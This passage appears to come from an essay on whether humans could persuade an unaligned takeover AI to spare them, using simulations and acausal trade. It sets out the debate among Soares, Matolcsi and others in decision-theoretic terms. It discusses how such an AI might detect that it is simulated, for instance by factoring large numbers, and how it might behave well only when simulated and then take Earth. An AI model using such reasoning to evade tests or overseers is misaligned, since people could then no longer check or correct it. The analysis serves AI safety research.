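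This argument fails if the humans would punish the AIs anyway. With a thousand simulations, an AI that refused would then lose pNH, or H planets, in expectation, while one that gave in would lose 0.999. An AI that faced people like this should give in whenever H was more than about one. Soares replies that opponents would then gain by being too stubborn or too foolish to back down, and others would adopt that strategy to exploit the AI. He thinks an AI that takes all its likely opponents into account will refuse even people who really mean it, but he presents this as a fairly strong guess. Whether he is right depends on how many of those opponents would change their behaviour in response to the AI's policy, which nobody knows.

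This objection applies to Nelson's original scheme, which he himself called a threat. In an example on his 2007 blog, an AI that cares about a reward signal gets 1 if it takes over without regard for people, and 0.999 if it leaves them reasonable freedom. But if it is simulated, it gets nothing unless it does so. It should therefore cooperate if its credence in being simulated is above 0.001. Without the simulators, the same AI could have been sure of getting 1. If it judges a policy by its average reward, the simulators' interference can only make it worse off, and it has reason to become an AI that doesn't respond to such threats.

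An early critic of Nelson's scheme suggested that the rogue AI would make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Threatening it in a simulation would then have no effect. A supporter of the scheme answered that this would be a mistake if the simulators were going to carry out the threat anyway. Let G be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it leaves Earth alone, K its chance if it uses Earth for computing hardware, and r the probability that it isn't simulated. An AI that can't understand the threat finishes with probability rK, and one that cooperates finishes with probability G. Not understanding is better only if rK is greater than G, which is unlikely for an AI that could finish almost as easily without Earth.

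Nelson also may not have been threatening every kind of AI. If an AI only wants somebody, somewhere, to finish the calculation, then his promise to let a cooperative copy finish it is an offer. Nobody in the success world would have finished it if Nelson had ignored the AI, so shutting down an uncooperative copy leaves the AI no worse off than if he had done nothing. Nelson separately considered an AI with an explicit goal of never letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments, even when giving in would help it achieve its other goals. An offer would fail with that AI too.

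Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to end up glad that he created it, partly for moral reasons and partly so that nobody can call his scheme a threat. Even an AI that refuses his terms normally gets a server to run on. The scheme seems to meet this goal for a paperclip maximiser, which loses nothing if it refuses and gains planets if it accepts. Soares thinks it fails for an AI that cares about its own experiences and gives every copy of itself equal weight, because such an AI would do better if most of its copies were not in simulations where they had to please someone.

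The difficulty is greater in a harsher version that Matolcsi suggests for AIs that mainly want to survive. If a simulated AI hands power to a successor that shares human values, he guarantees its survival. If it only leaves people alive and free, he tosses a coin to decide whether to switch it off, and if it harms them unnecessarily, its chance of survival is at most one in four. Consider an AI that thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated, and expects to survive for certain if it is real:

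| What the AI does | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Hands over power | 1 |
| Leaves people alive and free | 0.75 |
| Harms them | at most 0.625 |
| Has no simulators to worry about | 1 |

Handing over power is the best choice once the simulators exist, but even then the AI is no better off than if there had been no simulators. An AI that looks at its average chance of survival would therefore see the arrangement as a threat. Matolcsi instead compares each simulated AI with one that never existed, so even a one-in-four chance of a long life counts as a benefit. The earlier example, in which simulators switched off every AI that harmed its humans, has the same weakness. An AI that cares about the average of its copies has the best reason to treat that arrangement as a threat, although the example seemed to show that such an AI would give in easily.

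Greenblatt has another doubt about relying on AIs that give in. If simulations can sway a causal decision theorist, humans are unlikely to be the only ones who use them. Others could run their own simulations and demand concessions until the AI has nothing left. Greenblatt would then expect to bargain with whoever ended up with its resources. Matolcsi hopes that such an AI will think of human simulators first and promise to leave Earth alone before it thinks of anyone else, but he came to regard this as less likely during the discussion.

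### An AI that nobody bothers to simulate

In a 2025 debate about whether simulators could manipulate an AI's beliefs, one participant extended the argument about threats. Suppose certain beings would simulate an AI only to influence it. They have a reason to run the simulation if the AI would do what they wanted, but none if its decisions wouldn't change, in which case the probability that it is in one of their simulations is zero. An AI could then be right to think that it isn't simulated, because it ignores simulators.

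His opponent objected that an agent can't decide to disregard its own beliefs. It needs beliefs about its situation to choose an action, and if it already assigns a high probability to being simulated, no decision theory can remove that belief. The first participant admitted that nobody has a precise account of the reasoning he had in mind, which requires an agent to work out what would follow if its own decision procedure gave a different result.

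In the running example, suppose the humans simulate a takeover AI only if they predict that it will spare them. An AI that spares them and follows SIA has a credence of 0.50 that it is simulated, while one that kills them can be certain that it isn't. If both are causal decision theorists, each has good reason to stick with its choice. The first expects mercy to gain it about five planets and lose it half of one, while the second expects mercy to lose it a planet and gain it nothing. Neither is mistaken about its own position, and the thousand simulations give the second no reason to change its mind.

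An updateless AI can compare responding to simulators with ignoring them, without assuming that it is or isn't simulated. It could make certain that nobody would simulate it by ignoring simulators, which would protect it from their threats. But it would then miss their offers, so it still spares its humans.

The humans could remove the causal AI's second option by simulating every kind of takeover AI, including those they expected to refuse. An AI that follows SIA and is inclined to kill its humans would then have a credence of 0.50 that it was simulated, and would do better to spare them. This need not take many more resources, because the humans would reward only the AIs that showed mercy. They may have little choice anyway, if simulating an AI is the only way to find out what it would do. But they would have to be willing to run simulations they expected to achieve nothing, and the AI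 would have to believe they were willing.

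## What the AI can learn, and whose chance of success counts

So far, we have assumed that a takeover AI cannot tell whether its world is real. In the running example, an AI that found out it was in base reality would also learn that humans had failed and that nobody would ever simulate anything. Under SSA or SIA, its credence that it was simulated would fall to zero, and it would have no reason to spare anyone.

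Evidence short of proof could make the AI stop sparing its humans. With a thousand simulations, an AI that follows SIA starts out thinking it is about equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is a causal decision theorist, it stops sparing them once the odds reach ten to one that it is real, so a single observation more than ten times as likely in a real world as in a simulated one would be enough. With a million simulations, the observation would have to be about ten thousand times as likely.

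### Could it tell?

Soares thinks a superintelligence could tell whether it is simulated. In 2022 he criticised plans to keep an AI well behaved by raising it inside a series of simulations, so that it never becomes sure it has left the last one. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation today's developers could run, and an AI can check this by trying to factor a very large number, since prime factors are hard to find but easy to verify by multiplication. The AI could also make some very clever trades on the stock market. Within a day, a billion trades by ordinary people would respond to them, and Soares doubts anyone could fake those responses without simulating a great many human minds.

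Developers might tamper with the AI's memory so that it thought its world had passed these tests. Soares answers that a suspicious AI could build the factors it remembered finding into many later calculations. If the factors were wrong, errors would spread through its mind, and the developers would have to find and fix every one.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi accepts that today's developers couldn't fool a superintelligence. But his simulators would control a large part of a universe and would only need to fool an AI that had just taken over one planet. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, they could let life evolve on a real planet, surround it with fake stars and watch it with tiny robots. The stock market there would have real traders, and the computers would really factor numbers.

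Soares also gave an argument that requires no experiment. Suppose the simulators can imagine 2^N different takeover AIs but can't tell which few of them really arose somewhere. If they choose at random, they will nearly always simulate an AI that never existed. Soares concluded that if an AI gives probability r to being one of those that really arose, it should give only about r × 2^−N to being simulated. With N in the hundreds, nobody could run enough simulations to offset the factor of 2^−N.

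Matolcsi replied that the AI knows no more than the simulators do about which AIs really arise. The strength of its planet's gravity and the names of its makers are equally surprising whether it is real or simulated, so the factor of 2^−N applies to both possibilities and cancels out. If half of all civilisations align their AI and each of these civilisations simulates two takeovers, there are two simulated takeover AIs for every real one. A takeover AI should then be 2/3 confident that it is simulated, whatever else it knows about its planet.

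Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would agree with him, and Soares conceded while they were still negotiating the terms. He added that simulators could avoid the guesswork by waiting until another species in their part of the universe was about to build a dangerous AI. One commenter still thought a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out which histories were real, but admitted it was unclear how this applied to anything less powerful.

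### Binding itself before it looks

Matolcsi's scheme requires the AI to rewrite itself before it investigates whether it is simulated. Until then, it must not build successors clever enough to tell whether they are simulated, or start colonising space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to simulate a much bigger world. It must also avoid calculations that it expects would take the simulators a lot of computing power. After the rewrite, it can do all of these things. As it colonises space it will become increasingly confident that it is real, but by then it will have made itself unable to act on this against the people on Earth.

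The AI would prefer to investigate whether it is simulated and then spare its humans only if it is, because it would then never have to give up a planet in base reality. But the simulators would see it investigating and give it no reward. By the updateless calculation, it can therefore expect to gain 0 planets if it investigates first and about 9 if it commits to sparing the humans either way.

This kind of promise is hard to make because the AI has to change its own goals in a way that lasts and that its successors will inherit. That means solving a version of the alignment problem for itself. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed, and he thinks a sensible AI would do this work anyway before building anything smarter than itself. The scheme is more vulnerable to an AI that notices the truth without looking for it, because the AI can't choose to be ignorant of something it already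 knows.

### Paying for what it would do in reality

Suppose that every takeover AI can tell at a glance whether its world is real. A causal decision theorist in base reality then kills its humans. An updateless AI can now choose a policy that treats a simulated world differently from a real one. How well each policy does depends on what the simulators pay for:

| Policy | Simulators pay every simulated AI that spares its humans | Simulators pay only AIs that they predict would also spare in reality |
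|---|---|---|
| Spare in both worlds | about +9 planets | about +9 planets |
| Spare only when simulated | +10 planets | 0 |
| Never spare | 0 | 0 |

If the simulators reward the AI for behaving well in the simulation, its best policy is to behave well only there. It then collects the whole reward, and the humans of the failure world die anyway. The simulators therefore have to base the reward on what they think the AI would do in a real world, which makes the scheme a plain case of acausal trade. Watching the AI in a simulation doesn't help them much if it knows it is in one. They would have to understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behaviour in a real world.

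An AI needn't be updateless to accept this trade if success and failure both happen. In the universe of a million civilisations, a real takeover AI knows that a thousand groups of successful humans exist and may be predicting what AIs like it will do. If it is an evidential decision theorist, it can treat its own mercy as evidence that they will predict mercy and reward it, even though it is certain that it isn't simulated. In the two-world example, an AI that knows its world is real also knows that no successful humans exist to reward it.

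The AI might instead learn the truth slowly. Suppose it leaves Earth alone for a century, nobody reveals that its world is a simulation, and it concludes that it is in base reality. An updateless AI won't necessarily keep sparing people. If simulators always gave the reward within a year, its best policy would be to spare people for a year and then take Earth. It would have a reason to keep sparing them only if the reward depended on what the simulators expected it to do in later centuries. Matolcsi's reward does depend on this, because he would give it only after his own superintelligent advisers had checked that neither the AI nor its successors would ever harm the humans.

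### A planet for a world that never existed

An updateless AI that spares its humans even though it knows it is in the failure world gives up a planet for the sake of simulated AIs that never existed. This is the same kind of sacrifice as paying Omega $100 in counterfactual mugging, where you could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way.

Vladimir Nesov set out the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* and ruled out the easiest reasons for paying. You can't have committed beforehand, for example by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if you refuse, because you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum universe, so hardly any other version of you receives the $10,000. The takeover AI is in much the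 same position. It did not exist until after it was settled whether humans would align their AI, and in the two-world example nobody anywhere collects the reward.

One argument for policies like this uses the case of the hitchhiker stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if the driver can tell that he will pay once they reach town. Carlsmith points out that if you were that hitchhiker, you might gladly rig a bomb, while still in the desert, that would blow off your arm if you didn't pay. He asks why you shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay.

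DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, answers that the person in the desert and the person in town are in effect two different decision-makers, who share their values but have different information. Imagine your mother meets you and the driver in town, and the driver, too frail to hurt anyone, demands that she burn $5. She cares about your survival as much as you do, but you are already safe, and burning money won't make you safer. On DiGiovanni's view, your later self is in her position. If you can bind your later self, you should, but merely intending to pay doesn't bind it. He worries that people overestimate how much they can achieve with intentions they remain free to abandon.

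Wei Dai questioned this in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. DiGiovanni had said that he cares only about the real world. In that case, Dai asked, why would he ever want to bind his later self, who will know more about which world is real? It seems odd for a decision theory to tell a less informed person to overrule a better informed one who wants the same thing. DiGiovanni replied that the later self's extra information changes its incentives. Once in town, a person is better off keeping the money, but in the desert he is better off if the driver can predict that he will pay.

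Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows. His question points to an awkward consequence of DiGiovanni's position, which is that an agent like this will keep trying to restrict its own future choices, but that doesn't give the agent in town a reason to pay.

The two sides agree about an AI that binds itself while it is still unsure whether its world is real, as Matolcsi asks, but disagree about one that has known since it took over that its world is real. DiGiovanni would see no reason for that AI to give up Earth, but an updateless AI would still spare its humans if it thought simulators would have rewarded it for doing so.

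### How many branches succeed?

All of these calculations use a prior probability of success, p. Soares thinks that people often choose the wrong value for it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches that are all real. Someone can be 50 per cent confident that humans will align their AI without thinking that humans will succeed in half the branches that begin today. The problem may be so easy that a civilisation like ours solves it in nearly every branch, or so hard that it succeeds in almost none. A takeover would suggest that the problem was hard, and survivors in other branches who could reward the AI for sparing us would then be extremely rare.

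Soares illustrated this with a case in which humans could have won from their position only through 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. They survive in 2^−75 of the branches, or about one in 4 × 10^22. If the reachable universe contains 10^22 stars and the survivors offer the AI every one of them, their offer is worth about a quarter of a star to it in expectation. He later explained that 75 was the point at which the expected value of the offer fell below one star, and that he hadn't meant it as an estimate.

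Giving up a single planet is a smaller loss to the AI than giving up a star. But if the AI cares about losing a hundred-millionth of its universe to a year's delay, the survivors can't compensate it when success requires 27 or more lucky events.

Matolcsi asked why we should count only the branches that begin now. Any civilisation similar enough to ours might contain people who make the same promise, so the AI could count from two hundred years ago, when the outcome was much less settled. Soares saw a trade-off. People in a branch that separated from ours last year remember us and have reason to care about us, but if we are doomed, nearly all of them are doomed too. Branches that separated long ago include more survivors, but also many more lost populations for them to rescue. Matolcsi answered that the ratio of successes to failures is what matters. If there are a huge number of doomed branches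 to save, there are also a huge number of branches full of survivors who could save them.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argued that 2^−75 was inconsistent with Soares's choice of career. Suppose that the risk of takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never existed. Whether his parents had him or a different child depended on tiny quantum events, so a little luck several decades ago could have changed the share of surviving branches by about one in ten billion, which is far more than 2^−75. Greenblatt made a similar estimate for the past ten years. If slightly different weather had saved Soares from a week's illness, his extra work might have reduced the risk by about one in ten trillion. Matolcsi added that if the outcome were as settled as 2^−75 implied, Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets.

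Soares agreed that branches that separated fifty years ago could easily have turned out differently, because different people would have been born. For branches that separate today, he still guessed that a doomed Earth would need more than 75 lucky events. He said he was working for the worlds in which Earth only looks doomed, since those are the ones where his choices matter.

The argument from Soares's career seems to rule out an average as low as 2^−75 over everything we are unsure about. But Greenblatt acknowledged that his estimate averages over cases where Soares's work is useful and cases where it isn't. An AI that knew alignment had been nearly impossible might not accept this average. And even a share of one in ten billion would be too small to compensate an AI for a year's delay.

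### Should the AI ignore how hard alignment was?

Suppose that, before anyone knows how hard alignment is, there are even odds that 90 per cent of civilisations like ours succeed or that only a fraction 2^−75 of them do. Each successful civilisation sets aside B planets for AIs that would spare their humans, and each AI that spares its humans gives up one planet. The expected payment per civilisation is 0.5 × 0.9 × B, or 0.45B planets, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.55 planets. An AI that judges its policy by these odds should spare its humans if B is more than about 1.2. An AI that has learned that alignment is hard, and uses this knowledge, would need B to be more than about 4 × 10^22.

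The difficulty of alignment presumably depends largely on facts of mathematics and computer science that are the same in every branch, whereas a coin toss could have come out differently. If those facts make alignment hard, a world like ours in which it is easy could not have existed.

Greenblatt thinks that an updateless agent can ignore this kind of fact too. He imagined a counterfactual mugging in which Omega bases its offer on the 20th digit of pi. Omega doesn't know the digit when it makes the offer, but you could look it up before deciding whether to pay. He was defending a form of mutual insurance, in which civilisations agree, before they know how competent they are, that the successful ones will rescue the others. In one of his examples, three planets each have a 50 per cent chance of losing to an AI. If the chances are independent and any planet that wins gives up resources to save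 the others, everyone dies only if all three lose, which has a one-in-eight chance.

Soares objected that nobody wants to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. Greenblatt answered that the smoker might have joined the pool when he was ten. Soares also worried that failures would be closely correlated, because if alignment was too hard for us, it was probably too hard for most of the other civilisations that would want to join.

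Soares would accept some deals that involve ignoring a fact. In his view, Omega offers to pay you for making a decision that doesn't depend on the digit of pi, and you should accept if the payment is worth more than anything you could gain by using the digit, as it may well be for a distant digit. He is much more suspicious when the fact is closely tied to your basic ability to reason, and compares such an offer to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. Another commenter thought this suspicion was misplaced, because the successful humans' own AI would make the deal, and its ability to reason need not depend on how competent its makers had been.

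The difficulty of alignment is more closely tied to a takeover AI's reasoning than a digit of pi is. The AI has to solve a version of the problem to bind itself and to build successors it can trust, so it can hardly avoid learning how hard the problem is. It might still leave that knowledge out of its decision about Earth, where using it would save only one planet. But it would have to judge whether leaving the knowledge out was worthwhile without using it, and nobody has a complete theory of how to do that.

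It is also unclear how much the AI should ignore. Christiano is confident about judging his decisions from something like his state of knowledge in 2012, but he has asked whether he should go back further, perhaps to a state of not knowing his own values or basic arithmetic. DiGiovanni objects that there was never an earlier version of himself who lacked such knowledge and could have wanted to bind his later decisions.

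Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could make the problem less important by interfering with some of their AIs' calculations, so that these AIs wrongly concluded that humans had almost no chance of success. A real AI that reached the same conclusion couldn't be sure it was true. It would be in the same position as an AI that had seen something it might also have seen in a simulation, and it wouldn't have to take an impossible world seriously. Matolcsi isn't sure this would be ethical. A milder version is to simulate civilisations that are more disorganised than the simulators' own was, so that an AI whose makers looked hopeless might suspect it was in a simulation run by more competent humans.

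### Would the successful humans pay?

The success world's prior of 0.001 includes the chance that humans keep their promise after they succeed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the scheme when the time came, because acausal trade might turn out to be dangerous. Dai went further and said nobody today can make such a commitment, because nothing we do now will bind the people who would have to keep it.

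Matolcsi explained that he wanted to commit himself because he expected to change his mind. He is now afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets seems a small sacrifice to prevent it. A million years after a happy ending, he may see only ten good planets going to waste. He described the commitment as his present self yelling at his future self. Dai compared this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich, then ignores the vow as an adult.

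Matolcsi answered that if the child had solemnly promised only a hundred-millionth of his fortune, the adult would usually keep his word. Dai was not convinced. A rich person today hardly notices losing a little money, because each additional dollar is worth less to him than the last. But future utilitarians who used their resources to create as much value as possible might find every planet as valuable as the one before, so even a hundred-millionth would matter much more to them than it does to us.

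Humans who have succeeded are in a similar position to the person Omega asks for $100. They know how the coin landed, and paying can only make their own world poorer. DiGiovanni asked Dai why he expected his future self to follow updateless decision theory there. Dai said that if his future self did so, it would be because he thought it was right, not because of an earlier commitment. Soares also thinks commitments are irrelevant, but he expects some competent civilisations to pay for rescues anyway. He expects them to compare outcomes across all the branches and prefer the one in which everybody lives and the survivors are slightly poorer.

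One commenter pointed out that a young AI wouldn't know whether successful humans would reward it either. If it thought the chance was 50 per cent, it could still find the deal worthwhile. In the running example, the expected gain from sparing humans is about ten times the expected loss, so the AI would still spare its humans even if it thought a reward was only a fifth as likely as the example assumes. Matolcsi eventually settled for a weaker promise, that if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening the uncertainty was, and he will argue for the scheme and contribute to it himself unless someone has found a serious new objection.
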